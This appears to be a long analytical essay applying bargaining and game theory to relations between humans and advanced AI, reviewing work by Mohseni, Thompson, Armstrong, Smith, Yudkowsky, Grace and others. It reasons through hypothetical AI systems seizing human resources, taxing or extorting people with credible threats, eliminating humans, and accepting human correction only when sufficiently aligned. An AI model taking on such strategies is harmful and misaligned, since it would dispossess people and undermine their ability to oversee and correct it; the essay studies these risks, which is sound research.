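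In late 2026, AI still needs a great deal of human work, even in AI research, where it is strongest. In September the AI company Anthropic said that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, a self-reported figure (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied the company from August to October and estimated that its models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, METR found that the company's researchers used the models mainly as assistants, not replacements. METR saw internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't fully check the result. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating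 AI Development* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says that, in METR's view, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

None of these figures measures θ, the fraction of output that would remain if people stopped cooperating altogether. People still dig the mines, run the chip factories and repair the power lines. Data centres might keep working for a while without human workers, but over several years θ is probably close to 0, no matter how much of the research AI leads.

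Forecasts of when AI will stop needing humans differ widely. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate between Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, and Timothy B. Lee, a technology journalist, about when AI systems and their machines could keep growing in number even if every human died. Cotra thinks this point will more likely than not come within 10 years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance of coming within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10 to 20% chance that it never comes.

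Lee mainly argues that the physical world is slow. Robot hands are still far clumsier than human hands, robots break down and need repair, and much of the knowledge needed to run a chip factory exists only in the heads of the people who work there. Cotra replies that robots are limited more by their software than by their bodies, and that companies have strong financial reasons to automate chip production. She also thinks a very capable AI might invent a different route, such as small self-replicating machines based on biology.

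They agree that a weaker kind of independence would come earlier. An AI could use cameras and earpieces to tell unskilled people exactly what to do. Lee thinks this might be possible a decade or more before full independence, but would take tens of millions of people rather than the thousand Cotra suggests. In Mohseni's terms, θ would still be below 1, so humans as a group would have leverage. But individual workers would be easy to replace, so the AI might not have to pay them much.

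### Insatiable goals and the meaning of α

If humans have no leverage over an AI, then in any version of the model it needs some alignment for them to end up no worse off than before AI. The claim that it needs almost perfect alignment requires an extra premise, which Mohseni calls insatiable goals. Under this premise, as the AI's capability grows, the value it gets from an extra unit of resources rises without limit relative to what that unit is worth to humans at the share that restores their old payoff.

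The premise that resources are worth more to a more capable AI is natural if the AI's goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, since an AI that is ten times as capable gets ten times as many paperclips from the same steel. If its goal is to finish a particular proof or keep a particular factory running, extra resources soon stop helping. Mohseni points to a well-known argument that more resources help with almost any open-ended goal. This supports part of the premise, but it doesn't show that AI systems will have open-ended goals or that resources will keep gaining value for them as they become more capable.

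The minimum α depends heavily on the premise. If goal output were worth the same to the AI at every level of capability (κ always 1), the minimum α with s = 10 would be about 0.14 instead of 0.94 or 0.994, and about 0.21 for an AI with nearly all the bargaining power. In Mohseni's parameter search, among the cases where independence, bargaining power and the human cost of conflict were all high, the median α required was 0.984 with insatiable goals and 0.511 without them. No case without insatiable goals required an α of 0.9 or more.

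A figure like 0.94 should also be read with caution, because α weighs the AI's output against human welfare and the two have no natural common unit. If we count the same AI's output in batches of ten, its capability drops from 100 to 10 and the minimum α drops from 0.94 to 0.61. Mohseni acknowledges this and makes only one numerical claim about alignment, which is that in any fixed units the required α approaches 1 if goals are insatiable.

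The amount the AI would give up is easier to interpret. If restoring humans to their old level takes a tenth of the resources, an AI willing to sacrifice up to ten units of output will do it at a capability of 100, when that tenth yields ten units, but not at a capability of 1,000, when it yields a hundred. An AI willing to sacrifice a tenth of whatever it could achieve will do it in both cases. The premise is therefore an assumption about how an AI's generosity changes as it becomes more capable, and nobody has much evidence on that yet.

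### Would an independent AI leave humans alone?

A common objection to this argument is that economic growth will make humans cheap to support. If AI makes the economy a thousand times larger, people could live well on a tiny fraction of it, and refusing them that fraction would be pointless.

Mohseni agrees that growth lets an AI satisfy humans with a small share of its resources but replies that it doesn't give an uncaring AI a reason to do so. If the AI needs nothing from humans and they can't hurt it, giving them even a 0.01 share is still a loss. Growth does help if the AI cares somewhat about humans. When s rises as fast as κ, the output that the AI must sacrifice stays the same. At κ = 100 and s = 10, it gives up a tenth of its resources, or ten units of output. At κ = 1,000 and s = 100, it gives up a hundredth, which is again ten units, so the required α doesn't rise.

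Whether s can keep up depends partly on physics and biology. People need land, food and energy, and better technology can reduce the amounts they need only so far, while an AI with an open-ended goal can always use more. The objection is therefore strongest if AI greatly improves what humans can do with few resources, or if the AI runs out of uses for resources.

Barnett (2024) makes a different objection in the discussion below *Consider granting AIs freedom*, an essay on legal rights for AI systems. Barnett argues that as humans lose influence over the world, AI systems can harm them more easily but have less reason to. Hunter-gatherers, for example, almost never stand in the way of what modern city-dwellers want, so there is no point in fighting them. If hunter-gatherers controlled the major governments, people who disagreed with their policies might have a reason to.

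This is a good answer to the idea that an AI would attack humans because they might interfere with it, but it works less well if the AI wants what humans have. Many of the hunter-gatherers who lost their land to farmers were too weak to threaten the farmers' plans, but they lost it anyway because the farmers wanted it. A similar essay, *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, predicts that a misaligned AI would most likely cooperate with humans, avoid them or ignore them. But an AI that ignored humans could still harm them, just as a builder can destroy the habitat of animals he ignores.

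Barnett anticipates the comparison with wild animals and gives three reasons why humans would fare better. Humans can negotiate, trade and make agreements. AI systems might develop norms against harming weaker agents, because each could one day be the weaker agent. And humans might enhance their abilities enough to keep up.

Each of these reasons has a counterpart in the model. Being able to trade helps humans only if they have something to offer, which means θ is below 1. Norms among AI systems would protect humans if other AI systems punished violations, which would raise γ. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who argues with Barnett in the same discussion, doubts that such norms would be stable. He thinks most people follow norms because they want to fit in, and that AI systems without this motive would follow only rules backed by force. Enhancement could increase humans' leverage by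 making them useful or dangerous again, but they would have to keep improving as fast as the AI did.

Barnett also doubts that humans would end up worse off than if AI had never existed, even if AI systems extorted concessions from them, because the economy is positive-sum and AI would create a great deal of value. He adds that he hasn't fully defended this view. In the model, humans can end up worse off even when cooperation creates a lot of value. In the earlier example, human cooperation nearly doubles the AI's output and resources are ten times as productive in human hands, yet an AI with nearly all the bargaining power leaves humans with half their former payoff. A positive sum guarantees that some division would make both sides better off than before, but the parties may settle on a different one.

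The two positions are closer than they look. Mohseni accepts that δ would stay at 0 if an AI could get everything it wanted without touching what humans have. The mutualism would end, because humans would gain nothing further from trading with an AI that didn't need them, but they wouldn't be worse off than before AI. The positions differ on how likely this is, since competition for land, energy and materials is enough to raise δ above 0. The economics writer Noah Smith, who is generally optimistic about human wages, makes an exception for such competition. If energy can be turned into more computing, he argues, it might be profitable to let people starve.

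Mohseni has a further reply for the case in which the AI's goals are satiable and humans are cheap to feed. People may also value being able to correct the AI, and a correction can stop the AI from achieving its goal. In an extended model, an AI with nearly all the bargaining power accepts human control only if α is at least

ρg / (ρg + c)

where c is the weight that humans put on control, g is the value of the AI's goal on a scale from 0 to 1, and ρ is the probability that humans use full control to correct it. If c is 0.5 and g is 1, the AI needs an α of about 0.29 when ρ is 0.2 and about 0.62 when ρ is 0.8. So the more likely humans are to use their control, the more the AI has to care about them before it will put up with it. This requirement doesn't grow with capability, and it doesn't depend on insatiable goals.

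This argument depends on the assumption that no increase in comfort could make up for losing all control. Barnett would probably reject that, since he says a comfortable retirement would be enough to make creating such AI systems worthwhile for him personally. People who agree with him can consider themselves better off than before AI even if they have no power to correct the AI, as long as it keeps providing that retirement.

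## Would a much stronger AI rather trade than take?

Many people who expect humans to do well alongside AI rely on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at making everything. Critics reply that a strong enough AI could take what it wanted instead of trading. Economic models of predatory rulers suggest that the AI might take a lot without paying but leave humans enough to keep them producing.

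### What comparative advantage leaves out

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, explains comparative advantage with hamburgers and cat videos in *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*. A person needs 10,000 joules to make either one. An AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video, so it is far better at making both. But the AI could make four hamburgers with the energy it uses for one video, while the person could make only one. If the person trades a video for two of the AI's hamburgers, the person gets two hamburgers using 10,000 joules instead of 20,000, and the AI gets a video using 10 joules instead of 20.

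Any price between one and four hamburgers makes both the AI and the person better off than they would be without trade. As Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* points out, comparative advantage doesn't determine how the two sides divide the benefits. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would pay little more than one hamburger, and the person would gain almost nothing.

The AI might also seize the person's energy. Trading saves it 10 joules per video, but with the person's 10,000 joules it could make 500 videos. Armstrong concludes that the AI would rather trade than do nothing, and would much rather seize than trade. If a failed attempt only ended the trade, the AI would gain on average from trying whenever its chance of success was above 1 in 1,000. Armstrong thinks it might try even with a 1 in 50,000 chance, which would make sense if it lost almost nothing by failing.

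A commenter on Simon Lermen's *Comparative advantage and AI* points out that the theorem of comparative advantage assumes each party can count on the other to leave it alone, because it shows that two parties do at least as well by trading as by leaving each other alone. In bargaining terms, it assumes each side's disagreement payoff is what it can make with its own resources. Armstrong accepts that comparative advantage will lead the AI to trade with humans if they already have guarantees of this kind, but the gains from trade don't create the guarantees.

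Armstrong gives several reasons why the frequent trade between strong and weak countries is a poor guide to whether a much stronger AI would trade with humans. Hardly any country is better than another at everything. Most of what makes a country worth invading is its people, who take time to win over, and its infrastructure, which takes time to rebuild. War also damages the attacker, whose leaders have to convince their own public to support it.

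### Will humans still have well-paid work?

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), Noah Smith uses comparative advantage to argue that most people could keep good jobs even if AI became better at every task. The argument depends on the total amount of AI being limited. Suppose an hour of computing can design drugs worth $1,000 or do a set of accounts that would take an accountant a day. Using the computers for the accounts would mean giving up $1,000 of drug design, so their owner would pay the accountant up to $1,000 to do them. If AI got better at designing drugs, the accountant could earn more.

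In his 2026 repost of the essay, Smith stresses that he claimed only that such jobs are possible. He also makes the exception for energy described earlier, which can reverse the example's conclusion. Suppose the land and energy that support the accountant for a day could instead power computing worth $1,500. Whoever controls the land then does better without the accountant, even though the accountant's work is still worth $1,000. Smith's argument works if AI is short of something people don't live on, such as chips, but fails if it is short of land or energy.

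Lermen doubts that a shortage of chips would last, since companies keep building hardware and can run a copy of an AI on each new machine. Cheaper chips don't lower the accountant's pay as long as every chip can be used for something much more valuable. But if companies can build chips whenever it is profitable, the price of an hour of computing will fall towards the cost of supplying it. If that cost is $2, nobody will pay the accountant more than $2 for the day.

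Comparative advantage still holds when an AI is much stronger than humans. But as *On comparative advantage and AGI* explains, it determines who should do which task to maximise output, not what anyone earns, and a person can have a comparative advantage in work that pays too little to live on. The essay compares people to horses, whose numbers in Europe have fallen by about 90% since 1890. Horses could still have pulled some loads, but the work was often worth less than their feed.

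Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* gives a rough guess of a 1 in 3 chance that human wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100 years. The essay adds that people could still live well on dividends, government benefits or charity. This is a reasonable answer to a worry about jobs, but it is less reassuring if the AI is strong enough to take the companies that pay the dividends.

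Few defenders of comparative advantage claim that it is enough by itself. Lermen was responding to Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind and built an online tool showing how humans and AI systems would divide tasks. Krier has said that human flourishing would also depend on other mechanisms.

### Seizing the land or replacing the partner

*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (Yudkowsky, 2024) applies the objection to the whole planet. Earth receives less than a billionth of the sun's light, so an AI that surrounded the sun with solar collectors and left a gap for Earth would lose only that fraction of the light. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but that doesn't give him a reason to pay.

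Humans might offer the AI something in return for sunlight. Yudkowsky replies that Arnault wouldn't pay you $77 for a cookie, even if he would get $77 worth of enjoyment from it, because he can buy cookies for less elsewhere. Likewise, humans would have to use the sunlight to make something worth more to the AI than anything it could make with the same sunlight. The person in Armstrong's example has a comparative advantage in videos but falls short of this requirement by a factor of 500.

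The test assumes that the AI could take the sunlight without losing anything. If seizing the person's energy did damage worth 600 videos, the AI would be better off trading. It also assumes that the AI wants all the sunlight it can get. Yudkowsky expects this because an AI content with a little would be less profitable, so companies would go on to build a more driven one.

Yudkowsky also mentions the European settlers who took land from Native Americans, and Lermen makes a similar comparison. A commenter objects that the two sides traded a great deal, especially in furs and deerskins. Both accounts can be true, because the settlers relied on Native hunters for furs but could farm the land themselves.

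Mohseni lists Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy among those who informally reached the same conclusion about mutualism. They write that an AI that wants a trading partner might still eliminate humans and replace them with a better one. In that case, gains from trade would not give the AI a reason to keep humans in particular. They add that even an AI that respected property rights could ruin people by talking them into one bad deal after another.

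### Why people don't trade with ants

People who doubt that AI would trade with humans often say that humans don't trade with ants. The usual explanation is that ants are too weak and have nothing we want. Katja Grace (2023) thinks this explanation is wrong, because ants could do many jobs that are hard for us, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, finding leaks in walls and keeping other insects off crops.

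Grace estimates that a colony of a million ants could live on about $3 worth of sugar a day and might work for $5. A colony that strips a small carcass in three weeks moves about 70 grams a day, which is probably more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria. A human cleaner would cost more than the ants. People couldn't get the work by force either, because killing the ants and taking their dirt doesn't clean the floor.

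Grace argues that we don't trade with ants because we can't tell them what we want or what we would pay. If we could, even "leave the house and we won't poison you" would be a good deal for both sides. An AI will be able to talk to us, so our not trading with ants gives little reason to think it won't trade with us.

Lermen replies that language would not be enough, because ants can't understand a new task or carry it out, and humans might be just as limited from the AI's point of view. He also notes that people can't build reliable robots as small as ants, whereas a very capable AI could build something better than a human worker. I think this second point would matter more even if the first were true.

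 Ants would be worth hiring in Grace's examples because nobody can build a cheaper ant.

Grace accepts that AI systems may eventually be able to do everything humans do, which would make us less useful to them than ants could be to us. But this need not happen as soon as AI becomes powerful, and humans might still fill various niches for some time.

### Sanctions and escape

The uncaring AI in Thompson's four models wants zinc to make paperclips, and humans own the zinc. Each model gives humans a different way to protect themselves.

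In the first model, humans have a government that can punish theft. Suppose the AI gains 10 from trade and 15 from an unpunished theft, but loses 20 from a punished one. Humans lose 8 if they leave a theft unpunished and 5 if they recover the zinc and punish the AI. They will therefore punish theft, and the AI, expecting this, will trade. Humans receive the market price for their zinc, which is their best outcome in any of the models.

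If humans would lose 12 by punishing the AI, they would let the theft pass, so the AI would steal. Whether it steals therefore depends on what humans would lose from the punishment as well as what it would lose itself. Thompson's examples of punishment include fines, limits on electricity or computing, and loss of internet access. Thompson also expects humans to tolerate some minor thefts, just as societies tolerate some crime because preventing all of it would cost too much.

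In the second model, no government can punish the AI, but equally strong rivals control the neighbouring areas. If the AI takes everything, people will move to a rival that takes less, taking part of their mining capacity with them. A patient AI therefore takes only some of the zinc, so that people stay. It never pays for zinc, because taking a little is still more profitable than buying. Humans avoid ruin but lose part of what they produce in every period.

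This protection works only if there is a rival that takes less, perhaps because it needs less zinc. It also covers only what people can take with them. Miners can't take the ore when they leave, so an AI that mainly wanted the ore would have little reason to keep them.

### A monopolist that taxes

If the AI systems collude, or one of them is far stronger than the others, people have no outside option. This is Thompson's third model, in which a patient AI takes only part of what humans produce so that they keep producing.

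Let φ be the AI's patience, meaning the value it places today on one unit of zinc that it will get one period from now. Suppose seizing everything yields 100 once and 5 a period after that, while taxing yields 30 every period. Taxing is worth 30/(1 − φ) in total, and seizing is worth 100 + 5φ/(1 − φ). The AI taxes if

30/(1 − φ) ≥ 100 + 5φ/(1 − φ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − φ gives 30 ≥ 100 − 95φ, so φ must be at least 70/95, or about 0.74. If the AI seizes, it gets an extra 70 now but 25 less in every later period.

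Thompson expects an AI to be patient because it can make backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. If a period is a year, 0.74 is also a lenient requirement, since only an AI that discounted the future by more than about 36% a year would fail it. But an AI that expects to last a very long time may still have reasons to hurry. If it had a 30% chance each year of losing its territory to a rival, it would seize everything now. It would do the same if it could invest what it seized and earn more than 36% a year, even if it cared equally about every year. An AI might have such opportunities during very rapid growth.

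Under taxation, humans get whatever the AI finds it profitable to leave them. Suppose they would produce 100 without a tax, and that each percentage point of tax reduces this by 1. A tax of 50% then raises the most revenue. Humans produce 50, the AI takes 25, and they survive on the remaining 25, a quarter of what they used to have.

The AI might promise to limit its tax so that people would invest more, as some human rulers have done, but only if the promise increased its own revenue. Thompson acknowledges that the model also covers slavery. A patient owner would provide food, healthcare and education if these raised output, and would avoid cruelty that reduced it.

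### Payment in advance

In the fourth model, humans refuse to produce more than they need unless the AI pays in advance. Thompson bases it on a study of trade with bandits in Africa. The AI has only one chance to take from humans. If humans mine only enough zinc for themselves, the AI can steal the little they have, ignore them, or pay for more.

Suppose trade is worth 10 to the AI and ignoring humans is worth 8, because it can use its time elsewhere. If the AI pays in advance, it has to wait for the zinc, so the trade is worth only 10φ today. It will pay if 10φ ≥ 8, or φ ≥ 0.8. Humans then deliver the zinc, because the AI would otherwise take what little they have. If φ is lower, the AI ignores them and they live at subsistence level.

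In the models Thompson describes, humans receive the same top payoff when the AI pays in advance as when a government can punish theft, and much more than under taxation. These payoffs don't fit Thompson's description of human welfare as getting worse from each model to the next. They suggest that an AI with a single chance to steal could be better for humans than one that rules them permanently.

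That result depends on the model's assumptions that the AI can't force people to work and can't take back its payment after they deliver the zinc. If it paid in food or machines, a much stronger AI could collect the zinc and then confiscate whatever people hadn't used. Humans would be safer if the AI paid them with something it couldn't take back, such as a medical treatment.

### The AI has to want what humans produce

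The tax example shows how much humans' protection depends on their output being hard to replace. The AI's income falls to 5 a period after it seizes everything. If it could put its own machines in the mines, its income would fall by less, and it would have to be more patient to prefer taxing to seizing.

| AI's income per period after seizing everything | Minimum φ for taxing |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.74 |
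| 15 | 0.82 |
| 25 | 0.93 |
| 30 or more | The AI always seizes |

Once the machines can bring in 30 a period, the AI gains nothing by keeping human taxpayers, however patient it is. Similarly, in the credit model, the AI would have no reason to pay and wait if it could make its own zinc so cheaply that buying from humans was worth only 8. And if the land people lived on was worth 12 to the AI, it would take the land instead of paying for zinc or ignoring the people.

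Patience can even be dangerous for humans. In the discussion of Lermen's essay, one commenter argues that people would do better to feed mosquitoes stored blood than to eradicate them, if the two species could make a deal. Another replies that killing humans would take an AI effort only once, but it could use their resources forever. Suppose humans use resources worth 10 a period to the AI and produce goods worth 6 to it, so that it loses 4 a period by keeping them. If eliminating them would use up resources worth 40, the AI will do so if it is patient enough that φ is above 0.9, and otherwise leave them alone.

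Thompson appeals to comparative advantage to defend the assumption that the AI would want human output. The AI might be better than humans at mining zinc but prefer to spend its processing power on designing tiny machines or on interstellar engineering. This is Smith's argument, with the same exception. The AI has a reason to leave the mining to humans if processing power is scarce, but not if it can get more by using the land and energy that humans depend on.

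Thompson also considers a self-sufficient AI that has no interest in human goods but harms people through pollution. Humans might pay it to pollute less, and they would be willing to pay more if the harm were greater. But it's hard to see what they could pay with if the AI needed nothing from them.

### Competition among AIs and among humans

When several AI systems want human cooperation, they may bid against each other for it. In Mohseni's model, humans can work with only one AI. The winner becomes fully productive, while the others produce only a fraction θ of their full output. An AI that wins by offering humans a share x keeps 1 − x of its full output, so the AIs raise their bids until 1 − x equals θ, where winning is no better than losing. Humans then get a share of 1 − θ.

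Competition between AIs can give humans the full value of their cooperation, which can make a large difference. In the earlier example with θ = 0.5, a single AI with nearly all the bargaining power left humans with a payoff of 0.32, about half of the 0.63 they had before AI. With two AIs bidding, humans would get half the resources and a payoff of 0.99. But competition can't make humans' cooperation more valuable. If θ rose to 0.95, they would get a share of only 0.05 and a payoff of 0.39, no matter how many AIs were bidding.

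Even this requires the AIs to be real competitors. Mohseni notes that copies of one model, or systems run by the same developer, might bargain as one party. The AIs must also trade for human cooperation instead of seizing it, so humans would need some way to stop working with an AI that broke its promise.

Competition among humans has the opposite effect, because identical groups of suppliers undercut one another down to their disagreement payoff. If that payoff is 0.32, as in the same example, all of them are worse off than before AI, even if the AI depends on them completely. If the groups' disagreement payoffs differ, say 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the first group can win the contract but can't get more than 0.3, because the second would undercut it.

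The same problem affects Thompson's credit model, which treats humanity as a single player. If any mining town could supply the zinc, the AI could give its advance to whichever town asked for the least. The towns would undercut one another until the payment left them barely better off than at subsistence. They could avoid this by bargaining together, but each town would be tempted to make its own deal.

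A supplier therefore has leverage only if the AI can't get the same thing from someone else. Control of advanced chips might provide this leverage, but mainly to the people who control them. In Mohseni's example, 5% of people control what the AI depends on, and they stay above their pre-AI baseline without any alignment until θ passes 0.92. To stay above theirs, everyone else needs the AI to have an alignment α of 0.81 when θ is 0.5, and 0.96 when θ is 0.9. They need more because Mohseni assumes that they have less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict. If they matched the controlling group on both, they would need no alignment at θ = 0.5.

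## How do threats change the division?

A party with no good alternative to a deal can still improve its terms by making the other party's alternative worse. A union, for instance, can call a strike that costs its members their wages, because the strike also hurts the firm. The models so far took each side's losses from failed talks as given. In 1953, Nash extended his theory to let the parties choose threats, which determine those losses.

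### Choosing what happens if talks fail

Each party first chooses what it will do if there is no deal, and has to stick to that choice. They then bargain, with the results of those choices as the disagreement point. Both sides would rather agree than suffer the threats, so in this model neither carries out its threat, and the threats affect only the terms of the deal.

Suppose the parties have a total of T to divide, in money, and their choices would leave the AI with d_A and humans with d_H if talks failed. Each gets its disagreement payoff plus half the surplus, so the AI gets

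d_A + (T − d_A − d_H)/2 = T/2 + (d_A − d_H)/2

and humans get T/2 − (d_A − d_H)/2. Each side therefore receives half the total, plus or minus half the difference between the two threat payoffs. The AI wants this difference to be as large as possible and humans want it to be as small as possible. Only the difference matters, so a threat that would cost both sides 1,000 has no effect on the division.

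For example, suppose an AI and humans can produce 100 together, and each would have 0 without the other. If neither makes threats, they get 50 each. Now suppose the AI can inflict 80 of harm on humans while losing 10 itself. Failed talks would leave the AI with −10 and humans with −80, a difference of 70. Half of that difference moves from the humans' share to the AI's, so the split becomes 85–15. If humans can respond with 40 of harm while losing 5 themselves, failed talks would leave the AI with −50 and humans with −85. The difference falls to 35, and the split becomes 67.5–32.5.

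A threat's leverage is the harm it would do to the other side minus what the threatening side would lose by carrying it out. The AI's threat has a leverage of 70 and the humans' threat has 35. Each point of leverage moves half a point from the threatened side to the side making the threat. The most destructive threat isn't always the best one. If the AI could also do 200 of harm while losing 150 itself, it would still prefer its original threat, because the larger one has a leverage of only 50.

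A weak party can therefore gain a lot from being able to destroy value while losing little itself. If humans could do 60 of damage to the AI's data centres while losing 1 themselves, they would get 44.5, even though the AI could still harm them more than they could harm it. A party without any such means has to concede part of its share, as in the example, where humans lose 35 to a threat that the AI never carries out.

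Humans can even end up with less than nothing. If the AI could do 150 of harm at a cost of 10, its leverage would be 140, and the formula would give it 120 out of a total of 100. Humans would have to pay the extra 20 out of what they already owned. Even if the two sides had nothing to gain from each other (T = 0), a leverage of 70 would get the AI a payment of 35.

### Threats by a stronger bargainer

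These figures assume equal bargaining power. When the AI has bargaining power p, its threat increases its payoff by

p × harm − (1 − p) × cost

With p = 0.9, the AI gets 90 without any threats. If it threatens to do 80 of harm to humans, and would lose 10 itself by doing so, it gets 161. That is the whole 100 being divided plus 61 that humans have to hand over from what they already own.

The humans' counter-threat no longer helps them. Carrying it out would cost them 5 and do 40 of harm to the AI, so a deal would gain the two sides 45 more in total. But humans get only a tenth of that gain, or 4.5, while their disagreement payoff falls by 5, so they pay 61.5 instead of 61. With p = 0.9, a human threat is worth making only if it would harm the AI more than nine times as much as it would cost the humans. When the AI is much better at holding out, humans' threats are therefore less effective,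 as are their offers.

### Would anyone carry out a costly threat?

All of this assumes that threats are binding. *Fifty Years of the Nash Program, 1953-2003* (Serrano, 2004) quotes a passage in which Nash acknowledges that the theory needs "a sort of umpire" to make the players stick to their threats and demands, and an AI and humans may not have one.

Suppose humans refuse to give the AI more than 50 and the talks collapse. The AI can either cause 80 units of harm and end up with −10, or do nothing and end up with 0. If it cares only about its own payoff, it will do nothing. Humans who foresee this can ignore the threat. The outside option principle leads to the same conclusion, because leaving the talks to carry out the threat is worth −10 to the AI, far less than the 50 it would get by staying.

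The outcome therefore depends on which threats the other side believes. With equal bargaining power, the possible splits in the original example are:

| Believable threats | AI gets | Humans get |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 |
| The AI's only | 85 | 15 |
| Both | 67.5 | 32.5 |
| The humans' only | 32.5 | 67.5 |

Humans have half the AI's leverage, but they get more than two thirds of the total if they can make binding commitments and the AI can't.

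In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) examines how a party might bind itself. He distinguishes threats from statements that only inform the other side of the speaker's incentives. A country that says it will fight if attacked may just be describing what it would want to do, whereas a driver who says he will ram any car that doesn't give way would rather not do so, both before and after the other driver refuses.

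But the driver does have a reason to make himself unable to back down. If he succeeds and the other driver knows it, the other driver gives way and nobody gets hurt. This partly answers the objection that a rational party would never carry out a costly threat. A rational party wouldn't want to carry out its threat once the threat had failed, but it may have given up that choice beforehand.

Schelling illustrates this with a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. But the seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet. A commitment of this kind therefore works only if anyone who could release the buyer is hard to reach or has their own reasons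 to refuse.

An AI could try something similar by handing the decision to a program that would carry out the threat automatically. Humans would believe the threat only if they could check what the program would do and were convinced the AI couldn't stop it. If the AI could rewrite the program after the talks failed, they would expect it to.

Reputation can also make a threat believable. Schelling points out that an insurance company can threaten to go to court more convincingly than a private driver can, because it has future claims to think about. An AI that bargained with thousands of firms and governments would have a similar advantage over any one of them. It might lose 10 by carrying out a threat against one town but persuade a hundred others to accept its terms.

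A party can also make a large threat more believable by dividing it into small steps. Humans might doubt that an AI would wreck a country's power grid over one refusal, but they would probably believe that it would cut the supply by 1% for each week without a deal. Each step does the AI little harm, and carrying it out makes the next one more credible.

The more capable side may not be better at any of this. In one of Schelling's examples, a man comes to your door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless you give him $10. He is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot. A government whose voters would punish any concession may be more believable than one free to compromise. Humans might sometimes benefit in the same way from being angry, divided or slow to change their minds, though the AI could fail to believe a threat that they would carry out.

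### When the demand is binding too

Schelling also says a threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than the victim. A driver might get his way by threatening to smash his new car into another driver's old one. This seems to contradict the leverage rule, because such a threat has negative leverage.

The two cases differ in what the parties commit to. In the 1953 model, both sides commit to threats and then make their demands at the same time, so the AI's wish to avoid its own losses still weakens its position. In Schelling's case, one side can also commit to a final demand. Suppose an AI binds itself to do 80 of harm to humans, losing 80 itself, unless it gets 95 of the 100. Its leverage is 0, so the formula predicts a 50–50 split. But the humans must now choose between 5 and −80, and they will take the 5.

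The same happens in the version with unequal bargaining power. As p approaches 1, the cost term (1 − p) × cost disappears and only the harm counts. The rule of harm minus cost is therefore a good guide when both sides can respond to each other's demands, but it underestimates an AI that can commit first.

Racing to commit first is dangerous, however. Schelling imagines people who bargain by letter and can make any offer final by signing it. If each signs before the other's letter arrives, they are stuck with incompatible demands. An AI that acts faster than humans is less likely to have this problem, unless the humans have already committed themselves, for example by passing a law against concessions.

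### Taking needs no commitment

Expropriation differs from the threats above because it can be profitable. If an AI can seize 90 of the 100 for itself, it would do so if humans offered less, so they don't have to wonder whether it has bound itself to seizing. In Schelling's terms, an AI that announced this would only be communicating its incentives.

Taking that benefits the AI also affects the terms differently from harm that leaves it worse off. Under the outside option principle, an AI that could leave the talks and seize only 30 would still get 50. If the same AI could commit to doing 80 of harm should the talks fail, at a loss of 10 to itself, it would get 85. An AI that is poor at taking can still get most of the total if its threats are believable.

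Ray and Vohra (2024) derive a similar distinction from axioms for bargaining in larger groups, where some members could break away and make their own deal. In their solution, the payoff available to a breakaway group only limits which deals are possible, much as an outside option does.

A human threat to destroy an asset can be more believable when the AI is about to seize it. Humans who destroy a power station normally lose the use of it. If the AI is about to take it anyway, they lose little or nothing more by destroying it first, unless the AI would punish them. This is also when the AI has the most to lose from the station's destruction. But the AI may be able to seize the station before they can act.

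### Trade or extortion?

Trade and extortion can look alike because in both, one party says what it will do if the other refuses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* notes that a robber or a drug company could say "your money or your life". The two cases differ in what would have happened to the listener without the speaker.

Most modern discussion of threats starts with a 1969 essay by the philosopher Robert Nozick. On his account, one person coerces another by credibly announcing that a choice will have bad consequences, which leads the other to avoid it. A proposal is a threat if refusing it leaves the recipient worse off than in the normal or expected course of events, and otherwise it is an offer. A robber's demand is a threat because his victim would normally keep both her money and her life. A salesman who calls about a holiday package is making an offer, since a customer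 who turns it down is no worse off than before the call.

In the example with 100 to divide, an AI that says "give me half or I won't work with you" is making an offer, because humans who refuse get 0, the same as they would have had without the AI. If it says "give me 85 or I will do 80 units of harm to you", it is making a threat, because refusing leaves humans at −80, worse off than they would have been without the AI.

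Extortion means obtaining a concession by a threat that leaves the victim worse off than if the threatener had been absent. The AI's threat meets this definition if we look at what happens when humans refuse, but not if we look only at the deal. The deal gives humans 15, compared with 0 without the AI, even though the threat reduces their share by 35. With p = 0.9, the deal would leave them with −61, so the threat would be extortion on either reading.

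It is often unclear which baseline to use. In an example from Nozick, a slave owner who regularly beats a slave offers to skip a beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with how anyone should treat a person. Nozick says that when the two baselines give different answers, we should use the one the recipient would prefer, which makes this a threat.

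The same problem could arise with an AI that has been polluting farmland for ten years and offers to stop in return for a payment. Humans would be better off than last year if they accepted and no worse off if they refused. Under the no-interaction baseline, the AI is charging them to stop a harm it causes. If we use last year as the baseline, an AI could turn any threat into an offer by carrying it out for long enough.

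The no-interaction baseline also handles a case that is a problem for Nozick's account. *Coercion* (2026), a handout for an ethics course, gives an objection by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A merchant who raises his prices makes customers worse off than they expected, but he is only making them a poorer offer. Without the merchant, they would not have the goods.

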